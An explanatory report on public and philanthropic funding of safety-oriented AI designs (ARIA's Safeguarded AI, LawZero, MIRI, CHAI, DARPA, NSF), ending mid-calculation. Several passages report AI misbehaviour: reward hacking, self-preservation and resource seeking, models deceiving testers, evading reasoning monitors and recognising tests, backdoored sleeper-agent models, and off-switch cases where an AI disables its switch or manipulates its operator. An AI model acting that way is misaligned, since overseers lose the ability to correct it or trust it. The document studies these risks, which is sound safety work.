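# Government and philanthropic funding of alternative AI designs chosen for safety

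## What it means to fund a different kind of AI for safety

Most AI safety research takes today's leading models as given and tries to make them behave better or to find out how they behave. A smaller body of work starts from a different AI design, which its backers expect to be safer than the general-purpose models that companies now train to act on their own. Some governments and philanthropists fund this work.

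This account is mostly about two programmes. One is Safeguarded AI, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gives the programme's budget as £59m over four years and its aim as developing AI with mathematical proof that it will stay within agreed limits. The aim has since changed. The current programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, describes tools that fleets of AI agents could use to model and verify critical systems, starting with cybersecurity.

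The other is LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 to build "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it (LawZero, 2025). LawZero started with nearly US$30m from donors including Schmidt Sciences and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn (Waters, 2025, *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*).

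### How companies make the leading models

A leading model begins as a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed it enormous amounts of text, and often images and sound. The network predicts what comes next, and after each mistake an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make later predictions slightly better. The result is a "base model", which has a broad store of information but isn't specialized for any particular task (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

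The post-training method that matters most here is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer or attempts a task, and a scoring process rewards good results and penalises bad ones. The score may reflect which answers people prefer, or it may come from an automatic check on mathematics or computer code. Developers then connect the model to a memory, a web browser and other tools, and the combined system can work towards a goal with little supervision.

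Developers choose the data and how the model is scored, and they get whatever behaviour scores well on that data. Nobody writes that behaviour down as a set of rules.

### Why some researchers distrust this route

One complaint is that the route produces goals nobody asked for, because a score is only a stand-in for what developers want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an apocryphal nail factory. The factory made masses of tiny, useless nails when its quota was set by number, and huge, useless ones when it was set by weight. Experiments have found a similar problem in AI. In one that Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that they were correct, without making them correct more often.

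An AI can learn the wrong goal even when the score used to train it captures the aim exactly. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the end of the level. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only when the coin was in its original place.

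More alarmingly, a very capable system that plans well but has a wrong goal may try to stay switched on and gain resources, even if nobody rewarded it for either, because both help with almost any goal. It might also go after the reward directly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare this to a bear cub that does tricks for fish and, once grown, realises that it can just take the fish. Pre-training is a further worry because a model can imitate the many examples of self-preservation and deceit in human writing.

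These arguments have unequal support. The coin game is a toy example. The result about seizing rewards applies to an ideal reward-maximiser under stated assumptions, and real language models may not be much like one. Models have deceived people and disabled oversight in laboratory tests, but mostly in situations that researchers designed to elicit such behaviour. Newer models also do not always behave worse than earlier ones. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a leading model of September 2026, reports that it was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The overview also reports that Astra could evade the monitors that read its written reasoning when testers instructed it to.

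Another complaint is that nobody can check these models properly. Researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output, because a model spreads information across a vast number of connections. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that products in mature safety-critical industries must often meet a numerical reliability threshold, whereas computer scientists cannot yet offer "robust, quantifiable assurances" that a model will avoid a given harmful behaviour.

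Testing fills only part of the gap. Testers can find faults, but a clean result may mean that they looked in the wrong places. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated over several months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper also gives an example where testing does yield a number. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may start to behave more aggressively around such cars. Tests are even less informative when a model can recognise them. The evaluation group Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often did so, and judged its own tests of the model to be of limited use, as Transformer reported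 in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra, launched on Thursday, is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model"* (2026).

Dalrymple and colleagues find hope for AI safety in the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade; with better theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The comparison fairly illustrates the value of theory, but it assumes that an equally usable theory can be found for AI.

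Two of the people making this case have led the programmes they argue for. Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, runs LawZero, and David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was the first director of ARIA's programme. The safety report's account of the problem deserves more trust than either programme's account of the solution, because more than 100 experts contributed to the report and it recommends no policy.

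### What a safety funder can buy

A funder who shares these worries can pay for fixes to mainstream models, such as better training methods, filters for harmful requests, and monitoring of agents as they work. Developers combine these measures so that the failure of one does less damage, which the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls "defence-in-depth". A major advantage of such fixes is that they can be applied to models people already use.

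Funders can also pay for tests of those models. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the danger from misaligned AI agents inside those companies, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also reviews companies' own safety arguments, such as Anthropic's about models that automate research (METR, 2026). Tests like these make models safer only if companies and governments act on the results.

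The remaining choice is to pay for a different design, and that alone is the subject here.

The line between alternative and mainstream AI designs is not sharp, because an alternative design may contain a conventional neural network. The approach of Dalrymple and colleagues would allow the central AI to be an ordinary, opaque model, provided that a proof covers what it does. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio proposes that a non-agentic AI could estimate whether another AI's planned action is likely to cause harm and, if so, reject it. The other AI might well be a mainstream agent, and LawZero's short-term plan builds on existing language models. These designs differ from mainstream AI in how the whole system is arranged, especially in what must happen before it is allowed to act.

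### Five terms

A *world model* is an explicit description of how part of the world behaves that can be used to predict the effects of an action. A driving handbook's table of braking distances is a simple example, since it gives the distance a car needs to stop from a given speed. A table for dry roads gives distances that are too short on ice, and any safety proof based on a world model can likewise fail if the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this risk for a simple case. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of one in a thousand, that minimum is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

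A *safety specification* is a precise statement of what must not happen, often a limit on the probability of harm. The maximum load posted in a lift is an everyday example, since anyone with scales can check whether the passengers exceed it. "Never give harmful advice" is not a safety specification until someone has defined harm and decided how small a chance of it is acceptable. Aviation has a specification for catastrophic failures, which must occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

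Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification in every case that the world model covers. A *verifier* is a small, trusted program that checks such proofs. Finding a proof is usually harder than checking it, just as a hard sudoku may take an hour to fill in, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute without trusting the person who filled it in. A powerful but untrusted AI could therefore search for the proof and produce a proof certificate, the equivalent of the finished grid, for the verifier to check.

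An *agent* chooses actions to bring about goals. A taxi driver told to reach the station by noon is an agent, while an app that only estimates the journey time is non-agentic. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide agency into goal-directedness, intelligence and "affordances", the range of actions open to the system. They argue that removing any one of the three removes most of the danger of losing control. However, a harmless predictor can still be turned into a goal-seeking system, as when a passenger asks the app about every possible turning and always takes the fastest.

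A *Bayesian posterior* is the set of probabilities assigned to competing explanations after taking the evidence into account. To calculate it, you multiply how likely each explanation was beforehand by how well it predicts the evidence, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. Suppose nine in ten mushrooms of a certain shape are edible and the tenth is poisonous. The one in your hand has a ring on its stem, as do 40% of the edible kind and 80% of the poisonous kind. The products are 0.36 and 0.08, so the chance of poison is 0.08 out of 0.44, or about 18%. The mushroom is probably edible, but eating it would still be foolish. A system that keeps the whole posterior can decline to eat it because of that 18% risk, which a system that keeps only the most likely explanation would ignore.

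### Five conditions for the bet to pay off

Funding a different AI design reduces the risk from AI only if the design can be built, is safer than what it replaces, is capable and cheap enough for real work, and is adopted by people who could choose something else. The grant must also make this happen sooner than it otherwise would have. Later sections test the programmes against these five conditions.

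A design is less likely to meet all five demands than any one of them. If each had an independent 80% chance of being met, all five would be met about a third of the time. At 50% each, the figure drops to 3%. The demands are not really independent, since a cheap system is easier to get adopted, but a good prototype is still only weak evidence that a design will meet them all.

When designers proposed these systems, it was unclear whether anyone could build them at full size. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say that methods for approximating a Bayesian posterior had worked only on specialised theories, short enough for a network much smaller than those of leading models to handle, and that success at larger scale "remains to be shown". Dalrymple and colleagues concede that formal verification is often hard even for relatively simple computer programs, but they expect AI to make it much easier.

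Successfully building an alternative design does not guarantee safety. Even a perfect proof that a system meets its specification protects nobody if the specification is badly chosen. A non-agentic system can also help a person who means harm, by answering questions about weapons or by serving as the predictor inside a home-made agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues accept that preventing misuse will take security measures and law as well as technical design.

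Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues. If the trend since 2020 continues, the largest training runs would cost more than US$1bn by 2027. ARIA's entire £59m and LawZero's starting funds together would not pay for one leading system, so neither programme could expect to win by training a bigger model with that money. Each would have to get more out of less computing power, build on other people's models, or find a much richer backer.

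Adoption depends partly on competition. A company that holds back a model for extra safety work may lose customers to a less careful rival, and governments face a similar pressure when they see AI as a strategic asset. Dalrymple and colleagues say that solving the technical problem is not enough unless the solution is used worldwide. A guardrail, meaning a component that blocks another AI's action when the estimated risk is too high, is easier for a company to adopt than a full replacement because the company keeps its existing agent. The company must still accept delays and blocked actions.

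The last condition is counterfactual impact, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. ARIA's own rules require that a result be "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention", a requirement Ammann repeats in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, so the evidence has to be indirect. Part of that evidence is whether other money was available at the time, and ARIA said at the launch that very little research funding had gone into quantitative approaches to AI safety. Another part is whether companies later produced the same thing for their own reasons. If they did, the grant bought at most a head start, and its value depends on how long that lasted and whether anyone used it.

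## Before 2024: earlier grants for AI designed to be understood or controlled

Philanthropists funded this kind of work years before ARIA or LawZero existed. The most ambitious effort they supported was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, believing that greater intelligence meant better morals. Yudkowsky soon decided this was wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on making such AI safe, according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update.

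### MIRI's search for a replacement for gradient descent

Gradient descent is the algorithm that adjusts a neural network's numbers during training. It works on text, images and games, but the networks it produces are opaque.

MIRI's *2018 Update*, published in November 2018 under the name of its executive director, Nate Soares, describes a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would be transparent from the start. The new method had to be as widely applicable as gradient descent, but not as fast or as easy to use. Soares warned that it would not be able to recognize pictures of cats any time soon.

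Outsiders know little else about the design. Staff built software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. In the same post, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", so results would stay inside MIRI unless someone made a case for releasing them.

One reason for MIRI's secrecy was that a good theory of safe AI might also help companies build more powerful AI. Soares gave interval arithmetic as an example of work that is harmless to publish. It calculates with an upper and a lower bound for every number, which makes results more trustworthy but doesn't speed anything up. Probability theory, by contrast, helped researchers discover modern machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its results would resemble. Researchers also reported that they thought more freely when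 nobody expected them to publish. Soares admitted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit, to get criticism from other scientists, and to show donors that the work deserved support.

The largest donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, which gave it US$500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. A year later it awarded MIRI US$3.75m over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the change largely to an outside review by a highly regarded machine-learning researcher, who praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. The funder was still sceptical on balance, but it now saw a "nontrivial chance" that the research would prove extremely valuable.

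MIRI received two more two-year awards, US$2.65m in 2019 (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019) and US$7.7m in 2020. According to Open Philanthropy, a committee set the size of the 2020 award by pooling its members' judgments. The awards from 2017 to 2020 total US$14.1m. All of it was general support, which also paid for MIRI's older theoretical work and its training programmes, so it is unknown how much went to the search for new foundations. The review that had persuaded the funder covered published theory, but under the secrecy policy outside experts had no comparable paper from the new programme to assess.

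Progress was slow from early on, which MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) blamed partly on the usual difficulties of developing software. In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced the US$7.7m award as its largest to date, and eight months later it gave up on the programme as its main effort. Soares writes in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He did not know whether the cause was how they had carried out the work, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. They also stopped because of "a sense that we were moving too slowly", given how soon they thought AI might match human abilities in general. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the ideas. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than US$7.4m in total that year.

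By 2023 MIRI had turned to policy and communications, and was arguing for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In a discussion of the fundraising appeal of MIRI (2025), an employee gave a personal view that a "research push of 2020/2021", probably the same work, had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". Because the work was secret, outsiders can't check either claim. Publishing it would also have shown later teams which approaches to avoid.

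### Assistance games and the off switch

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on a less drastic idea, which keeps neural networks but changes the goal they are trained to pursue.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy awarded US$5.56m over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley under Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* (2016), the grant's main purpose was to establish AI safety as an academic field, and the centre's possible research topics extended well beyond any single design. Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that, after two years, the centre would be spending at least US$2m a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think reasonably well of it. These criteria measured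 whether the centre was well established rather than whether AI had become safer. Open Philanthropy later added US$200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and in 2021 it renewed its support with US$11.96m over five years. The three awards total about US$17.7m.

The design most closely associated with Russell's group is the assistance game. A person and a machine work towards the same goal, which only the person knows. The machine starts with a range of possible goals and narrows them down by watching the person's actions. In theory it gains nothing by fooling the person, because its success depends on what the person wants, not on how the person rates its work.

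Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether such a machine would let people switch it off. Suppose a software assistant is about to delete a folder of old files. It estimates a 75% chance that the files are junk, in which case deleting them is worth +4 to the owner. There is a 25% chance that the owner needs them, and then deleting them is worth −8. The assistant can do one of three things:

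- Delete the files at once. The expected value is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = +1.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Announce the plan and leave the off switch working. The owner knows what is in the folder, lets the deletion go ahead if the files are junk, and otherwise presses the switch. The expected value is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = +3.

Waiting scores two points higher because the owner's decision contains information the assistant lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome from its action.

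The advantage disappears if the assistant has no uncertainty. If it is certain the files are junk, it expects +4 whether it waits or not, so even a tiny chance that the owner will press the switch by mistake gives it a reason to disable the switch.

Human error also weakens the result for an uncertain machine. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth 0.75 × 4 × (1 − q) − 0.25 × 8 × q, or 3 − 5q. That is better than deleting at once only if q is below 40%. For an assistant that is 95% sure the files are junk, the cut-off drops to about 10%. So when the machine is more confident, a lower rate of human error is enough to make overriding the owner look worthwhile. People would sometimes want the machine to do this. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But designers can't prevent unwanted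 overriding by making the machine as unsure as possible, because it would then be useless.

A later paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), studies assistance games under their other name, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It considers a machine whose designers made a mistake in describing the range of things people might want. Even with a careful owner, a single sign error can be enough to make the machine ignore a shutdown command.

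*Human Control* (2023) describes a case in which an operator wants one of three options and an AI can manipulate the operator before hearing the request. The manipulation changes the request in a regular way, so an AI with a correct model of the pattern can infer the operator's real preference. Its expected score is then higher than the +2/3 it would get by leaving the operator alone and doing as asked. If its model is wrong, it scores −2/3, which is worse than the zero for shutting down. The off-switch theorem still holds despite both objections, but it protects people only if the designers have correctly described how human wishes relate to human behaviour, which is a demanding condition.

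### What reached products

Companies instead trained their assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score reflects the answers people prefer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, describe RLHF as the dominant approach and assistance games as "a poorly studied method". They attribute this to the enormous amount of computation needed to plan while unsure of the goal, and to the need for an accurate model of how people respond to a machine, which RLHF does not require. Most earlier experiments with assistance games used small grids, about ten or fewer possible goals, and tasks such as collecting lemons.

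Laidlaw and colleagues went much further, with an assistant that helped players build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the player had in mind. On average, a simulated player completed 71% of the house with 200 building actions when working alone, and 80% with 158 actions when the assistant helped. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too tall and the player broke one block, it removed the rest of the excess. This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems. However, a computer can score a house made of blocks exactly, unlike most of what people ask of a chatbot, and the paper leaves training language models to future work.

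Existing assistants may therefore lack the property that the off-switch argument depends on. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a machine supervised by fallible people must explicitly represent its uncertainty about what they want, and that the single definite predictions of standard neural networks are not enough.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for games played over many rounds. In the long run, the person and the assistant together earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. The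 63% guarantee assumes that the person also follows a prescribed learning algorithm, which people don't do when they use an assistant.

### Public money arrives in 2022 and 2023

The US military's research agency, DARPA, had already funded mathematically verified vehicle software through a programme called HACMS, but that software did not learn. In June 2022 DARPA (2022) invited proposals for Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which would combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit facts and rules. DARPA argued that each makes up for the other's weakness. It said that machine learning is opaque and needs unsustainable amounts of data and computing power, while symbolic systems can come with assurances about their behaviour but handle real-world uncertainty poorly.

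DARPA wanted new hybrid algorithms and a way to show that they deserved trust. One requirement, according to SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, was that a system keep working when its surroundings change or an adversary tries to fool it. SRI, a research institute in California, received US$5.4m from the programme. An autonomous vehicle using the technology would have to understand its whole situation and decide where to move while staying safe, according to Space War's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023). The programme's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, defined trust as confidence that a system can perform "an underspecified task". Trust in this sense is hard to establish through formal verification, which needs a precise specification.

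Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) uses Pentagon estimates to put ANSR's budget at US$9.6m for the 2023 financial year, US$14m for 2024, US$19m for 2025 and US$4m for 2026. These budget figures total US$46.6m, but actual spending may have differed. Only about a fifth of the total was budgeted for the first year, which ended in September 2023. By then DARPA had chosen its teams, and they were still exploring different ways to combine the two kinds of AI.

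The civilian programme followed in February 2023, when the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a call named *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, with Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures as co-funders. Open Philanthropy gave NSF US$5m to pass on to researchers looking for ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning. The call was for basic research leading to systems that withstand extreme events, along with ways to monitor them for unsafe behaviour. Its deadlines were in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF has since archived it.

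On 31 October 2023 NSF announced the programme's first awards, a total of US$10.9m for 11 projects, or about US$1m each on average. ExecutiveGov's examples include learning algorithms that take safety into account and a form of reinforcement learning guided by a written specification. These look more like improvements to mainstream machine learning than replacements for it. The programme had no results to show in 2023 because NSF announced the winners only two months before the end of the year.

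### The five conditions at the end of 2023

Nobody had yet built one of these designs at a useful size. MIRI's failure is the clearest evidence that they aren't feasible, but it is limited, because one small team's decision to stop after about three years doesn't prove that there is no alternative to gradient descent. Assistance games worked at a small scale, and the two government programmes were too new to judge.

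The best safety result was the off-switch theorem. It gave a precise reason to expect a machine that is unsure of its goal to behave better, but only under assumptions that a real product could easily break. Researchers had no full-scale system of this kind to compare with an ordinary assistant.

Both approaches were weakest on capability and efficiency. MIRI had never planned to match mainstream methods on speed or convenience, and assistance games needed more computation than researchers could manage outside simple settings. Companies already had RLHF, so they had little reason to adopt either approach. They also could not have adopted MIRI's work because they had no access to it.

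The grants did best on counterfactual impact, at least in creating research that might not otherwise have happened. Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon, although Russell had applied to NSF for roughly US$7m to US$10m. The 2016 award therefore probably created CHAI or brought it forward. Open Philanthropy also supplied US$4.38m of the roughly US$6.4m in support that MIRI reported for 2020. Without that money, MIRI's search for new foundations would probably have been smaller or ended sooner, but no AI system in use is known to be safer because of it.

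## 2022 to 2024: the design of the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple proposed that an AI should have to pass a safety check before anyone let it act, whereas MIRI had tried to replace the opaque neural network and Russell's group had tried to change the AI's goal. Under his plan, an AI could run a power grid, for instance, only after a trusted program had verified a proof about what the AI would do there. Dalrymple developed the plan in an online post in December 2022, a thesis for ARIA in February 2024 and a paper with 16 co-authors in May 2024.

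### The Open Agency Architecture

Part of the idea came from the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues in *The Open Agency Model* that AI should keep the division of labour people use to build a factory or develop a drug. Some people explore plans, others choose between them, and others carry out the work or audit it. He thinks merging these jobs into one opaque process would have significant drawbacks and would only look simpler.

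In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Dalrymple, writing as davidad, proposed a design with three separate jobs. Some components would model the world and find out what people want, others would plan using that model, and others would act in real time. He cited MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that plans with a model of the game, as a sign that this separation need not reduce performance.

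The goal was enormous. The finished system would build infrastructure on a planetary scale, perhaps for decades, to bring the world safely through the period in which a badly designed AI could cause a catastrophe. Dalrymple listed four hypotheses that had to be true:

- Researchers can train a purely predictive world model that is accurate enough for the job and that people fully understand.
- People can identify a set of warning signs such that, if all of them stay near zero, humanity will very probably survive.
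- A program can check an AI's behaviour against the world model soon enough to matter. Other AIs may speed up the check but can't affect whether it is correct.
- An AI working to a time limit can perform well without fixing the future in place after the limit.

He found all the hypotheses plausible but was "pretty confident" only of the last. He also argued that if one of them was false, people would find out before deployment, so the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. That is convincing for the third hypothesis, since nobody would switch the system on without a proof. It is less convincing for the second, because a list of warning signs could look complete to every reviewer and still omit a crucial one.

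Few people could follow the plan at first. A group that had discussed it with Dalrymple thought the existing public explanations were insufficient, so they published *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* in April 2023. One reader of the original post called the plan far too ambitious and suggested starting with worlds much simpler than ours.

ARIA's version started smaller. Dalrymple's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI: constructing guaranteed safety* (2024), promised a demonstration in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, such as balancing an electricity grid, planning supplies or running clinical trials. The £59m budget was about 7% of ARIA's total funding, which The Next Web (2024) gives as £800m over five years. The older ambition remained as a long-term hope that proven systems would defend people against rogue AI, and that rival developers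 would see a reason to agree on using them. In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to his post saying that the thesis had largely replaced the post, but that he still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture.

### Why Dalrymple wanted more than tests

The thesis begins by criticising two common ways to decide whether a model is safe to release. One is evaluation, in which testers give the model a fixed set of prompts and estimate how often it responds unsafely. If the rate is low enough, the developer releases the model. But a low rate on those prompts is weak evidence about how the model will respond to others. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰ possible strings of ten words, so even a test of a million prompts covers almost none of them. Users also build software that calls a model repeatedly and feeds its answers back in, which creates many more untested conditions.

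In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can from an AI system. They can invent tests that a fixed list of questions leaves out, but they don't have time to try everything either.

Dalrymple wanted a different kind of claim, that the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p for every starting condition in an infinite family. A low average failure rate does not establish this. A grid controller that works on 364 days of the year and always fails on the coldest one has an average failure rate of under 0.3%, but its failure rate is 100% on the day people most need heating.

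The thesis also makes the stronger claim that current techniques can't be relied on even in combination. The only source it cites for this is the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who deliberately trained deceptive models and found that the deception survived safety training. This result shows that the techniques can fail, but not how often they fail on models that weren't deliberately trained to deceive.

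Dalrymple and colleagues rate testing a little more highly in their May 2024 paper. If two detectors each miss one dangerous input in 100, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. But they also point out that a developer could use cryptography to hide a trigger in an AI model, leaving testers who didn't know the trigger almost no chance of finding it. They recommend funding cheap tests and ambitious proofs at the same time. This seems right, because a proof covers everything in the world model, while a test uses the real system and may expose something the world model's writers forgot.

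### How the gatekeeper was meant to work

At the launch, ARIA described the gatekeeper as an AI that keeps other AIs within agreed limits. In the thesis, it is a whole workflow that starts with several copies of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). Developers would fine-tune each copy for a different job. For example, a grid operator might want an AI to decide when batteries charge and which power stations run.

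Some copies would help engineers write the world model, a mathematical description of the grid. One might question the engineers, another extract equations from scientific papers, and a third fit the model to measurements. Descriptions from different fields would have to connect, because a lockdown during an epidemic, for example, changes electricity demand. Dalrymple wanted a general language in which experts could describe whatever their problem involved, rather than a fixed list, written by programmers, of everything that exists in the world.

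**Writing the specification.** Another copy would discuss risks and benefits with the people affected and help turn their decisions into numbers, such as a maximum probability of a blackout.

People would audit every change to the world model or the specification in a version-control system, like those programmers use to track edits to software. This is the most important human work in the design, because the proof assumes the world model is correct. The thesis limits the AI copies that help with modelling to roughly human-level ability, but allows the AI that searches for proofs and the controller itself to be far more capable than people. This difference makes sense because the verifier would reject a bad proof from a deceptive proof-searcher, but a deceptive modelling assistant could slip a false assumption past the reviewers.

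Developers would train the AI that runs the grid to be easy to verify as well as good at its job. They might make its neural network smaller, or also train it on situations in which earlier versions broke the specification.

Another AI would look for a proof that the controller meets the specification from every starting condition in the world model, and deliver the result as a proof certificate.

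The verifier accepts or rejects the certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code. After a rejection, the training system would receive an error message or an example of the failure and try again. A safe controller can fail this check because it is too complicated for anyone to find a proof of its safety. If the verifier accepts the certificate, a group representing the people affected would still decide whether the benefits justified the remaining risk.

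While the main controller ran, a monitor would compare sensor readings with the world model to detect when the real grid no longer behaved as the proof assumed. The thesis also suggests a backup controller, based on a design called the black-box simplex architecture. Before each action, a fast verifier checks whether the backup could still very probably bring the grid to a safe state afterwards. If it could, the main controller acts. If it couldn't, or if the check doesn't finish in time, the backup takes over. The check before the previous action has already established that the backup could very probably recover from the current state. The backup only has to keep the grid safe, so it can be much simpler than the main controller. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that an off switch would not be enough because turning off a controller can itself be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car.

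### A sample specification

The thesis gives an example of a specification that an AI might have to meet. The probability that somebody is harmed who would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing must be under 1 in 10,000. In slightly simplified symbols:

P[ ∃v : H(v, AI, ω) ∧ ¬H(v, nothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

The symbol ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The letter v stands for a person, and ω stands for one complete outcome of all the unknowns, such as the weather, the demand for power and any equipment faults. H(v, AI, ω) means that v comes to harm when the AI is in control and the unknowns turn out as ω. H(v, nothing, ω) means that v comes to harm in the same circumstances when the AI does nothing.

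A hypothetical set of a million pairs of simulations shows how the formula works. The two simulations in each pair have the same weather and the same faults, but the AI acts in only one of them. In 300 pairs, a storm cuts power to a patient's home ventilator whether or not the AI acts, so the formula excludes them. It counts the 80 pairs in which the AI disconnects a district that would otherwise have kept its power and someone there is hurt. That is a rate of 0.00008, so the controller passes, but it would fail with 120 such pairs.

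A controller that never does anything passes automatically, so the gatekeeper also needs a specification of success at the task. The formula counts harm to one person and harm to a thousand as the same event, and it does not count people the AI saves. The period it covers also matters a lot. If 1,000 separate grids each had a 1 in 10,000 risk per year, the chance of at least one harmful event somewhere would be about 9.5% a year.

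Someone must also decide what "nothing" means. For a power grid, the sensible comparison is with the existing operators staying in charge. If "nothing" meant that nobody ran the grid, there would soon be a blackout and almost everyone would come to harm in the comparison case, so nearly anything the AI did would be acceptable under the formula.

"Harmed" needs a definition as well. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest scoring outcomes from 0 to 1 and choosing a default score for what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and a different action would have led to a better one. If a normal electricity supply scores 0.8, an avoidable power cut that scores 0.3 is harm, but failing to raise the score from 0.8 to 0.9 is not. The researchers call this only a starting point and admit that it would be very hard to apply in a complex world model.

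### A certificate for a power grid

One kind of proof certificate on the thesis's list is the barrier certificate. For the grid controller, it would be a formula that gives each state of the grid a risk score and meets four conditions:

- The score is never negative.
- It is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- It is 0.0001 at the start.
- From any state that is not yet unsafe, the average score one step later is no higher than the present score.

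If such a score exists, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.0001. Across a million runs of the grid, the starting scores add up to 100. If each run's score is frozen when the run becomes unsafe, the expected total stays at or below 100 however long the runs last, because scores never rise on average. Each unsafe run adds at least 1 to the total and no run adds less than zero, so on average at most 100 of the million runs can become unsafe, which is 1 in 10,000.

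In symbols, let V be the score, x₀ the starting state and Sₙ the frozen score after n steps. Then

P(unsafe by step n) ≤ E[Sₙ] ≤ V(x₀) = 0.0001.

The limit is the same for every n, so it holds for all time. By the same rule, a gambler who starts with one penny, can't borrow, and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching £100.

A toy grid shows what the verifier would have to check. After a fault, stress on the grid is at level 1. At level 0 the fault is over, and at level 5 there is a blackout. In the world model, stress rises by one level each minute with probability 1/11 and falls by one with probability 10/11. Give levels 0 to 5 the scores 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. From level 3, the average next score is

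(1/11) × 0.1 + (10/11) × 0.001 = 0.01,

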